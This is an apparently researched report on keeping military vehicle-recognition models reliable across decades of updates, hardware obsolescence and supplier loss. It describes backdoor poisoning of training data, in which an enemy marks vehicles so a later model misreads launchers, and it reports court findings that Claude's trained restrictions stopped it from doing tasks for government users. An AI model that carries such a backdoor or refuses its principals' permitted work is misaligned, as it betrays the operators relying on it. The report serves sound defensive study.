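
A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If an aircraft sees about 120 vehicles on each flying day, chance alone makes the share of unsure labels vary by about 2 percentage points. Standard approximations then give these averages:

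| Threshold h | Flying days between false alarms | Flying days to detect a rise from 5% to 8% | Flying days to detect a rise from 5% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 338 | 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 938 | 6 | 38 |

With 200 aircraft that each fly 100 days a year, the lowest threshold would produce about 290 false alarms a year and the highest about 21. But at the highest threshold, a small rise would take 38 flying days, or more than four months, to detect. A model version replaced every quarter would be out of service by then. Combining data from many aircraft would reveal a fleet-wide change sooner, though it could hide a fault in one camera.

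An alarm shows only that something has changed. The first snow of winter may set one off without causing any errors. It is worse when the model makes errors and no alarm goes off, which can happen when the model is confident but wrong. For example, if an enemy starts using captured tanks, the images, the labels and the model's confidence may all look normal.

Directly checking for errors requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was in each image. Researchers sometimes have ground truth for their tests. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) reports that a CUSUM-based method missed 61 of roughly 990 faults in 45 motors and raised nine false alarms in a test without drift. The researchers could count the misses because they knew where the faults were.

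In combat, nobody has a list of the vehicles actually present to compare with the model's detections. A vehicle may be behind enemy lines, or a strike may have destroyed it. Crews also tend to check the objects that a model flags, so the vehicles it misses go uncounted.

Even when aircraft collect the data, armed forces may not keep or label it properly. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the US Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission until Maven's developers asked for the recordings. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, military volunteers, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The American agency that runs part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

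### Mission data files as a precedent

Air forces already update one kind of recognition data as threats change. Modern fighters carry mission data files, which include a library of enemy radars and other threats and help the aircraft tell friend from foe. The files stay fixed between releases. Air Combat Command, which oversees American fighter units, describes a cycle in which specialists detect a threat's emissions, analyse their effect, reprogram the files and send them to aircrews.

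A new F-35 mission data file normally takes three months to produce. In 2024 a Navy and Air Force team produced one in six weeks for a Marine squadron whose carrier had received early orders to the Middle East, but it still arrived two weeks after the squadron did, according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024). The file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, and testers checked it in a laboratory before release.

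The services want to update the files faster. Aviation Week's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* described a planned system that could update the F-35 within hours of detecting a new radar signal. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, the commander of the Air Force wing that reprograms the files said he was "not sold yet" on the automation tools companies had shown him.

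Much of this practice would suit a learned component. Warrior Maven's *F-35 Combat Missions Now Have Operational Threat Library Mission Data Files* reported that the F-35 library covers 12 geographical regions, and an air force could likewise keep a separately tested frozen model for each region. Ukraine's developers have found that small, specialised models analyse drone footage more accurately than one large model, according to CSIS. A permanent team could test and release new versions as threats changed, while each version stayed fixed in flight.

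The comparison with a threat library is weaker for testing. A library consists of separate entries, so engineers can usually add a radar without rewriting the other entries. They can also have the aircraft report a signal as unknown if it matches no entry, whereas an ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it knows.

Shaya's radar experiments show that updating such a classifier for only some vehicle types can make it worse at identifying the others. When none of the types had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network's accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Shaya then added images at the test angle for all but a few types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network misidentified most of them as types that had the new images.

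## What happens when the processor, tools, data or supplier disappears?

An air force that freezes a model still needs a processor to run it on, software that can load it, and engineers who understand both. It will probably lose at least one of these over thirty years. Armed forces have long experience of replacing discontinued parts, and most of that experience applies to the processor. They have much less experience of losing a model's data or the company that trained it.

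### Managing obsolescence

*Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (OSD, 2022), usually known as SD-22, is the Pentagon's guidebook on the loss, or impending loss, of companies that supply items, raw materials or software. That would include a company that stops supporting a model. DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, lists the guidebook's six steps as prepare, identify, assess, analyse, implement and strategise. In practice, a team lists the parts it depends on, forecasts when each will go out of production, works out when a shortage would start to ground aircraft, compares the remedies and carries one out.

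The international standard on obsolescence, IEC 62402, applies to any organisation that depends on another for the things it uses. Its current edition, IEC's *Obsolescence management* (2019), replaces the 2007 edition's guidance with requirements. Users must have a plan for managing obsolescence and strategies for limiting it during design.

Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), in *New DMSMS Resolutions*, note that SD-22 describes nine remedies and gives an average cost for each, drawn from a 2014 Department of Commerce study. They include these:

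- **Life-of-need purchase.** The air force buys enough parts, before production ends, to last until the aircraft retires or gets a new design.
- **Repair and reclamation.** Technicians mend failed parts or take working ones from retired aircraft.
- **Substitution.** A different part does the same job, sometimes after modification and testing.
- **A new source.** Another manufacturer makes the part, or emulates it by building a new chip that behaves like the old one.
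- **Redesign.** Engineers replace the board, or the whole system around it.

The Pentagon has long used emulation to replace simple chips that nobody makes any more. A modern AI processor has billions of transistors and would be far harder to copy. The realistic options for the invented fleet are to buy a stock of boards or to redesign.

### How many spare boards?

Suppose the fleet's processor board goes out of production in 2035, but the fleet needs it until 2060. The 200 aircraft fly 60,000 hours a year, or 1.5 million hours over those 25 years. If a board fails once every 10,000 flight hours and technicians cannot repair it, the air force should expect 150 failures.

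With exactly 150 spares, it would have about an even chance of running out. If failures are independent and equally likely in every hour, their number X follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that s spares are enough is:

P(X ≤ s) = Σ e⁻¹⁵⁰ × 150ᵏ / k!, added up from k = 0 to k = s

This reaches 95 per cent at 170 spares. The number of failures typically varies from the expected 150 by about 12, the square root of 150, so a margin of 20 boards is usually enough.

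A stock of 170 spares does not allow for error in the estimated failure rate. If boards actually fail once every 8,000 hours, the air force should expect about 188 failures, and the chance that 170 spares are enough drops from 95 to about 11 per cent. By 2035 the fleet would have flown only 300,000 hours and had about 30 failures, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the number of spares needed for 95 per cent confidence to about 200. Boards may also fail more often as they age, and some may deteriorate in storage.

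### Buying stock or redesigning

G. Zell Porter of Boeing proposed a simple way to make this choice in a 1998 white paper, *An Economic Method for Evaluating Electronic Component Obsolescence Solutions*. An air force that delays a redesign has to buy more of the old parts now, but it can put the redesign money to other uses in the meantime. If it redesigns after Y years, the total cost in today's money is:

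C(Y) = p × S(Y) + R / (1 + d)^Y

Here p is the price of a board, S(Y) is the number of boards needed until the redesign, R is what the redesign would cost today, and d is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a future expense matters than a present one.

The table applies the formula to the fleet, with a price of $50,000 per board, a discount rate of 7 per cent and enough spares for 95 per cent confidence at the assumed failure rate. All of these prices are invented.

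| When to redesign | Boards to buy | Total if R = $4m | Total if R = $8m | Total if R = $12m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | $4.0m | $8.0m | $12.0m |
| After 5 years | 39 | $4.8m | $7.7m | $10.5m |
| After 10 years | 73 | $5.7m | $7.7m | $9.8m |
| After 15 years | 106 | $6.7m | $8.2m | $9.6m |
| Never | 170 | $8.5m | $8.5m | $8.5m |

If the redesign cost, R, is $4 million, the air force should redesign at once. At $8 million, it should wait five to ten years, and at $12 million it should buy all 170 boards and never redesign. Because R includes the cost of recertifying the new board, an expensive approval process gives the air force a reason to keep using old hardware.

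Porter's formula leaves out storage, the price of the new boards and any second redesign. A board that entered service in 2040 might itself go out of production around 2050. Researchers at the University of Maryland later developed MOCA, a tool that looks for the best redesign dates across a whole system. For a learned component, Porter's formula also doesn't account for the old board's inability to run a larger and better model.

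### When the software becomes obsolete

Peter Sandborn, an engineer at the University of Maryland, argued that planners were neglecting software, which he saw as half the obsolescence problem. *Software Obsolescence* (Sandborn, 2007) describes software as complicating the familiar mismatch between short-lived electronic parts and long-lived systems. According to a textbook chapter of the same title, the cost of redesigning software, moving it to new hardware and requalifying it is at least as high as the corresponding hardware costs in most complex systems. Yet tools for managing obsolescence dealt almost entirely with hardware.

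Researchers in this field distinguish several ways to lose software. A change elsewhere in the system can stop a program from working, a supplier can end sales and support, storage media or file formats can become unreadable, and people with the necessary skills can leave. Any of these could affect the fleet's classifier even if nobody has changed its weights.

Hardware and software also force changes on each other. A new processor needs a new driver, the driver may work only with a recent version of the software that runs the model, and that version may no longer open a file from 2030. Engineers would then have to convert the model before testing it, and the conversion could introduce errors.

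### The same weights on a new chip

Moving a model to new hardware can change its outputs because computers round numbers. One common 16-bit format can store 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a processor starts with 2,048 and adds 1 twice, it rounds back to 2,048 each time. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and different chips and compilers add them in different orders.

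Engineers may also change the number format to make a model faster or smaller. An 8-bit format has only 256 possible values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. Most of these changes are tiny, but they can change the model's answer when it scores "bus" and "missile launcher" almost equally.

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofmann and Böhme ran image-recognition networks with fixed weights and inputs on 75 computing platforms and found that the numerical results differed between them. On ordinary processors, the main cause was how the chip grouped its calculations. On graphics processors, the main cause was the software's choice of method while the model was running, and the same machine sometimes gave different results on different runs.

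Converting a model between software packages can do much more damage than rounding. In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues converted three well-known networks between four packages. Some converted models crashed, and in the worst case every label differed from the original model's. A failure on that scale is easy to spot in testing, so smaller discrepancies are probably more dangerous.

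Compressing a neural network can cause errors that are not apparent from its overall accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that compressed networks kept nearly the same overall accuracy, but the losses fell disproportionately on a small subset of images. If that subset included ambulances, an authority that compared only overall accuracy before and after compression would miss the problem.

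Replacing the parts around the processor can also change a model's output. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, compared a model's labels for nearly identical photographs on several phones. For 14 to 17 per cent of the images, at least one phone produced a different label. Image processing and file compression accounted for much of the disagreement. A new board for the fleet might include a new image-processing chip, and a test that fed stored images straight to the model would miss the chip's effects.

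### Showing that the new board is equivalent

Under EASA's draft guidance, a team that changes the processor mainly has to revisit the evidence about implementation. It can get much of that evidence by comparing the old and new boards directly, provided that it starts before the old ones run out.

The team would first run a fixed set of images through the old board and store the model's chosen label and its scores for every label, then run the same images through the new board. If every number matched exactly, the old test results for those images would still hold. Exact matches are easier with whole-number arithmetic, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no total exceeds the largest number the chip can store. Designers who expect to change processors could choose whole-number arithmetic in 2030.

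If the scores differ slightly, the team can look for images whose labels might change. If no score moves by more than ε, a label can change only when the gap between the two highest scores is at most 2ε, because the top score could fall by ε while the next one rises by ε. With ε = 0.01, an image that scores 0.62 for "bus" and 0.30 for "missile launcher" keeps its label, but an image whose top two scores are 0.49 and 0.48 might not. The team can count these near-ties and examine them individually.

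New images may produce a larger change than any of the test images did. Engineers can sometimes calculate a guaranteed limit on the change from the network's arithmetic, but for a large network that limit may be too loose to help. They also need to test the complete board with its camera, at operating temperatures and full speed. A board that takes longer to process each image may skip frames and miss a vehicle that the old board would have detected.

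The air force should keep a few working old boards in a laboratory for such comparisons. These boards add only slightly to the 170 spares.

### What to keep for 2050

If the fleet's classifier starts to fail in 2050, its original developers may have retired. Their successors might have to rerun the old model, find out why the authority accepted it, or build a replacement. They would need the following:

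| What to store | Why engineers would need it |
|---|---|
| The weights and a description of the network | To run the approved model |
| Original images, with dates, places and camera settings | To see which conditions the training covered |
| Labels and the instructions given to labellers | To learn, for example, whether an armoured ambulance counted as military |
| Code, training settings and random starting values | To repeat the training |
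| Compilers, drivers and a machine that can run them | To load the old files at all |
| Test images and the outputs on the approved board | To compare a new board or model with the old one |
| Records of decisions | To find known weaknesses and the reasons for accepting them |

The weights need storing even if everything else survives, because repeating the training may not reproduce them. Zhuang and colleagues showed in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021) that randomness in hardware and software can make repeated training runs produce different models. Overall accuracy barely changed between runs, but performance on some parts of the data varied much more. An air force could make its computers repeat every step exactly, but in the study this sometimes made training several times slower.

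A programme also needs people who can use the archived files. It could ask engineers who did not build the model to rebuild one version from the archive every few years, while some of the original developers are still available to answer questions. If a rebuild fails in 2034 because a compiler or labelling guide is missing, the programme can still find it, which may be impossible in 2050.

### Who owns the evidence?

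An air force can archive only the code and technical data that its suppliers deliver. Britain's Chinook Mk3 helicopters sat in storage partly because the contract did not provide access to the source code. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (2006) described US Army and Air Force programmes that could not carry out their plans to maintain systems or find new suppliers because they lacked rights to technical data. In 2023 GAO listed a lack of technical data among the obstacles to the military maintaining the F-35 itself.

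GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2021) found that the Pentagon's guidance on intellectual property did not clearly explain how staff could obtain detailed manufacturing and process data. The nearest equivalents for a learned component are the training images, the labelling instructions and the code that produced the weights. An air force that has only the weights can run and test the model, but it would struggle to retrain it properly or explain its errors.

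Suppliers have good reasons to withhold this material. Their training methods may be their main commercial advantage, and they may have used the same images to build products for other customers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring rights in AI as conflicted. One compromise is escrow, in which a third party holds the data and code and releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. Escrow works only if somebody checks that the deposit is complete and updates it with every version.

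### When a supplier retires a model

Companies that offer general-purpose models over the internet regularly withdraw old versions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is much too short to replace and recertify part of an aircraft. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of such models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers continued access to them.

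An embedded classifier avoids most of this risk if the weights are on the aircraft and the air force has a permanent right to use them. The risk returns if the developers depend on an outside model, for example to label the training images. When the supplier retires that model, the next quarterly update may use labels from a different model that makes different mistakes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

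In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, a major AI supplier, within six months. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

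On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation followed in early March. A Pentagon memorandum then gave the department's components 180 days to remove the products from all their systems and networks.

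Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It said its usage limits came from knowing how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, it argued that the government was punishing it for its public views.

The Pentagon argued that it could not let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software would support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later placed more emphasis on the risk that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged update. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of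 new red lines". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the case, made a similar argument about operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026).

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in a law that refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than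 once, and that a dispute over a current operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the sort of danger the law was written for, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. The California ruling against the government and the Washington ruling against Anthropic therefore both still stood.

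### What the dispute means for embedded components

The Pentagon used Claude, a general-purpose language model, mainly through other companies' platforms. The dispute did not concern a classifier inside an aircraft, so it provides no evidence about how well such a component ages, but some of the facts that emerged in court are still relevant.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The deployed models were static, and updating one meant replacing the whole model after new security tests and evaluations. If the same is true of the fleet's classifier, it would keep working during a dispute with its supplier, but the supplier could withhold the next version or deliberately put a fault in it. The tests before each release would therefore have to catch deliberate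 faults as well as accidental ones. NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes would not help if the Pentagon approved a version without noticing the fault.

The government ended this relationship, although the supplier was willing to continue on its own terms. An obsolescence plan that covers only bankruptcies and discontinued products would have missed this risk. The same could happen to an embedded component, because the law at issue in the California case covers equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.

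Six months would be very little time to replace a supplier. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still completing the move in September, although a court had blocked part of the government's action. For the fleet, six months covers two quarterly updates from the existing developers. A new supplier would have to obtain the images, train a different model and produce evidence for it before the air force could install it on 200 aircraft.

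A supplier may restrict the use of a vehicle classifier by contract, even though the classifier cannot refuse requests as a language model can. Suppose a company agrees in 2030 to supply the classifier for crewed aircraft, and in 2040 the air force wants to put the same model in an armed drone that chooses its own targets. If the contract forbids this, the air force must renegotiate or find another model. It could insist on broader rights in 2030, but might lose a good supplier. It could also keep a second supplier's model ready, but would then have to test and approve both.

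## What can go wrong when a model is retrained?

Even if an air force keeps the same supplier, data and processors, a retrained model may be more accurate on average but fail on vehicles that the old one recognised. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) warns that the old safety case may no longer hold after retraining, so current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case each time.

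### A better average with 150 new mistakes

Suppose the invented fleet's test team has 10,000 stored images. The old classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly and its replacement 9,600. The team then compares the two models image by image:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

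The new model corrects 250 mistakes and introduces 150, which are the negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test images that flip from right to wrong:

150 / 10,000 = 1.5 per cent

Some researchers divide by the number of images the old model got right, as in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). That gives 150 / 9,500, or about 1.6 per cent. The two rates would differ much more if the old model were less accurate, so an authority that sets a limit on flips has to specify which rate it means.

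The two accuracy scores aren't enough to work out the number of flips, which are images the old model labeled correctly and the retrained model gets wrong. If the old model labeled 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the retrained model labeled 9,600 correctly, there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 flips. To count them, the test team needs the old model's label for every image, or the old model itself.

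The harm also depends on which images flip. Suppose 300 of the images show ambulances, and the old model got all 300 right. If the 150 flips were spread evenly across the images, the new model would get about five ambulances wrong. If all the flips were ambulances, it would get half of them wrong. Overall accuracy would be 96 per cent in both cases.

Someone should also look at the flipped images, because some of the stored labels will be wrong and a correct output can then be counted as a mistake.

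### Why equally accurate models differ

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared two copies of a large network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, yet their results differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would flip 5.2 per cent of the images from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

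Training reduces the average error, and many sets of weights reach about the same average while getting different images wrong. A retrained model can therefore misclassify images that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found these "negative flips" even when they started training from the old weights. When they doubled the number of training images per class, the error rate fell from 28.6 to 23.7 per cent, but 4 per cent of the test images still flipped from right to wrong.

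These rates are higher than the fleet's 1.5 per cent partly because the models make more errors. To allow for that, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative rate = flip rate / (old model's accuracy × new model's error rate)

For the fleet, this ratio is 0.015 / (0.95 × 0.04), or about 39 per cent. In an experiment that trained a smaller network twice on the same data, it was 30 per cent. The fleet's 150 flips are therefore plausible for an update that nobody designed to avoid them.

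In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, described a related problem called underspecification, in which the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developers end up with. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on stress tests such as pixelated images. Models for detecting eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

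Two versions of the fleet's classifier could therefore score the same on 10,000 summer images even if one is far more accurate in snow. Shaya's radar network had partly learned to recognise the ground, and networks from two training runs might rely on the ground to different degrees. A good result in snow for version 56 would be weak evidence about version 57, so the test team would have to repeat its stress tests for every version.

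Crews could handle flips more easily if they knew which labels to distrust. Yan and colleagues found that the models tended to be uncertain about images that flipped, but this uncertainty did not clearly separate those images from the rest. *ELODI* (2022) notes that flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence. An updated model can also lose resistance to deception. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old model withstood a manipulated image but the new one did not. A test on ordinary images would miss these cases.

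### Adding new vehicles and forgetting old ones

Flips from right to wrong are especially common when developers add classes, for example to recognise a new type of truck. Yan and colleagues trained an old model on 500 ImageNet classes and a new one on all 1,000. On images of the original 500 classes, 8 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong, about twice the rate they found when they instead doubled the number of images per class.

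Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, use margins to explain why a retrained model can misclassify inputs that the old model got right. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Suppose a picture of a bus scores 5 for "bus" and 2 for "truck", a margin of 3. If developers add a "minibus" class and the picture scores 4.5 for it, the margin shrinks to 0.5, and a slight shift in the weights can change the label. In their ImageNet experiment, doubling the number of classes raised the error rate on the original classes from 25.6 to 28.4 per cent.

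Developers can also make a model forget its earlier training by retraining it only on recent images. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it quickly lost the first skill. According to Picardi and colleagues, developers avoid this by retraining on a mixture of old and new data.

Retraining on a mixture of old and new images may not preserve a model's ability to recognise rare vehicles. Suppose 20 of the fleet's original 100,000 training images show an unusual type of ambulance. Training reduces the average error, which barely rises if the model gets all 20 wrong. If the air force keeps the original images and adds 10,000 each quarter, none showing this ambulance, the ambulance's share of the training set falls from 0.02 per cent to less than 0.007 per cent in five years. Developers can give rare images more weight,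 but only if they know which rare vehicles matter.

### Mislabelled and poisoned field data

Retraining on images from recent flights helps a model keep up with change, but it also lets errors from the field into the next version. Suppose the classifier labels a new type of ambulance "military truck", and busy crews confirm the label without checking. If developers treat these confirmations as correct answers, the next model will learn the mistake. If they also add some of these images to the test set with the same wrong label, repeating the mistake will raise the model's score.

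An enemy can also poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model something false. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added small stickers to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network recognised ordinary signs but misread most stop signs that carried the sticker. When they retrained a poisoned classifier of American signs to recognise Swedish ones, the weakness partly survived, and the sticker still lowered accuracy by about 25 per cent on average.

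That attack required control over the labels, which an enemy would not normally have, but an enemy does control how its own vehicles look when the aircraft film them. It could paint a distinctive mark on vehicles that analysts are likely to label as civilian, wait for a few updates, and then paint it on missile launchers. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem unless it included marked launchers.

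The air force can reduce both risks by having people label a sample of the images without seeing the model's answer, preferably with data from another sensor. It should also record the flight and labeller behind each image, so that developers can remove a suspect batch and retrain. Independent labelling takes time, which reduces the speed advantage of automatic retraining.

### What crews have learned to trust

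A crew that works with a classifier for months learns when to check it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues studied what happens to this knowledge when an AI system is updated. They asked people to decide whether items on a simulated production line were faulty, with advice from an AI system, and replaced the system partway through. The new system was more accurate, but the team could do worse if the new system made mistakes in situations where people had learned to rely on the old system.

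For example, suppose all 150 of the fleet's flips involve ambulances. The old model never mislabelled an ambulance, so crews have stopped checking its ambulance labels. They still check the labels for every other kind of vehicle and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ambulances, which crews do not check | 0 | 150 |
| Errors on other vehicles | 500 | 250 |
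| Of these, errors that crews miss | 100 | 50 |
| Errors left after the crew's checks | 100 | 200 |

The retrained model makes fewer errors, but twice as many get past the crew as before. If crews checked every label and still caught 80 per cent of the errors, only 80 would get past them and the update would be an improvement. The outcome depends on the crews' habits, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

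Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. The fleet's score is high, at 9,350 / 9,500 or 98.4 per cent, even though the new model now gets half the ambulances wrong. A warning to crews about ambulances would be more useful than the score. With quarterly updates, each aircraft flies only about 75 hours with each version, so crews have little time to discover its weaknesses themselves.

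*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, proposes reassessing throughout a system's life how people work with it. Assessors use two kinds of diagram to examine whether the design helps people anticipate what the system will do and stay in control in various scenarios. They record the conditions under which each assumption about the crew holds. They repeat the assessment when they update the safety case or when something in service suggests that an assumption has failed. In the fleet, one such assumption would be that crews check labels against another source, and assessors would have reason to re-examine it if a new version started to mislabel ambulances.

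### Reducing flips, and what it costs

Developers can train a new model to copy the old one's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Plain distillation would also preserve the old mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which puts more weight on images the old model got right. For each training image, they add a penalty to the usual error:

penalty = (α + β × c) × D

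D measures how far the two models' outputs differ, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, a difference counts six times as much where the old model was right. This weighting cut flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent in a test where the two models had the same design and training data. Raising β to 20 brought the flip rate back up to 6.9 per cent and increased the new model's error rate by about three percentage points.

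They achieved an even lower rate with ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. This evens out some of the chance differences between training runs, but every model in the ensemble has to run in flight. *ELODI* describes a way to train a single model to imitate an ensemble, so the extra computing is needed only during development.

Ricci and colleagues designed their method for updates that add classes. During training they add a bonus to each new class's score, so the model has to learn stronger evidence for the old classes. They then remove the bonus, which leaves the old classes with wider margins. This alone makes the model worse at recognising the new classes, so they also train it to imitate a second model that learned all the classes through ordinary training.

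| Method | Update | Flips without it | Flips with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Same data, trained again | 6.4% | 2.4% | Error rises from 30.3% to 30.5% |
| Ensembles of 16 models (Yan and colleagues) | Same data, trained again | 6.4% | 1.7% | 187 million weights in use instead of 12 million |
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Classes doubled | 8.1% | 7.1% | Error rises from 23.7% to 24.1% |
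| *ELODI*, as tested by Ricci and colleagues | Classes doubled | 9.2% | 7.6% | Eight extra models to train |
| Margin preserving training (Ricci and colleagues) | Classes doubled | 9.2% | 6.1% | One extra model to train, and a setting to tune |

Focal distillation works well when the two models differ only by chance, but it helps much less when the number of classes doubles. In that case, even the best result in the table leaves about two-thirds of the flips. Most air force updates would add far fewer classes at once, so flip rates may be lower in practice.

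A cheaper option is to blend the old and new weights. *RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with showing that this can reduce flips while keeping much of the update's benefit. In its simplest form, developers choose a number a between 0 and 1 and calculate:

blended weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × new weight

If developers blend the old and new models, the aircraft still runs only one model. But the two models need the same design, and blending usually works only if the developers started training the new one from the old one's weights.

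The air force could also keep the old model on board. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that run both models and choose between their answers or combine them. The fleet could send every disagreement to the crew, who would then see all 150 flips, the 250 corrections, and any images to which the models gave different wrong answers. That would be a manageable 400 to 650 of the 10,000 images, but the processor would need room for both models.

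None of these methods should pursue zero flips above all else, since an air force can already achieve that by keeping the old model. Imitation is a particular problem when the meaning of an image has changed. If an enemy has begun to use captured tanks, for example, a method that rewards agreement with the old labels will help preserve an answer that is now wrong, so developers would have to correct those labels first.

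### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) has an unusually full public record for a military retraining system. The Navy started it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for the armed forces. It was meant to keep mine-recognition models on underwater drones up to date.

Taylor (2024) reported in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* that operators of one type of drone used to have to pull out the software and mail it to engineers, who returned it six months later. AMMO separated model updates from hardware maintenance. In a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, officials said the Navy could now send a model to a drone remotely when the drone surfaced.

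Five companies supplied the main tools, according to ExecutiveBiz. Domino's platform connects the others' software. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes monitoring tools that compare field data with the training data and help engineers investigate misclassifications. Another tool groups similar images so that developers can find new kinds of target faster, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*. Developers then retrain the model, and Latent AI's software compresses it and adapts it to the drone's processor.

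Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that the time to retrain for a wider range of threats fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to deploy to the drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. It is unclear whether the two six-day periods overlap. A Marine officer who led the project for the Defense Innovation Unit separately said deployment took less than a week.

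The work has expanded beyond mines. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that a new award would widen its scope, and Domino won a much larger Navy contract a year later.

Much less is public about how the Navy checks an updated model. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* page describes a pipeline in which models "can be validated and redeployed quickly". Slides by Chen (2025), a Navy captain, mention validating a model's performance and recording its lineage (where it came from). Neither source gives a pass mark, a description of the test images or a count of negative flips. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* page describes compression with "minimal accuracy loss" but gives no figure. A test before compression would miss any errors that compression introduces.

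A Navy commodore quoted by Domino said the Navy had updated its models while "remaining confident in their performance". His confidence may have been justified. An independent laboratory has tested this family of drones for the Navy since 2002, and the Navy has an obvious reason not to disclose which mines its models miss.

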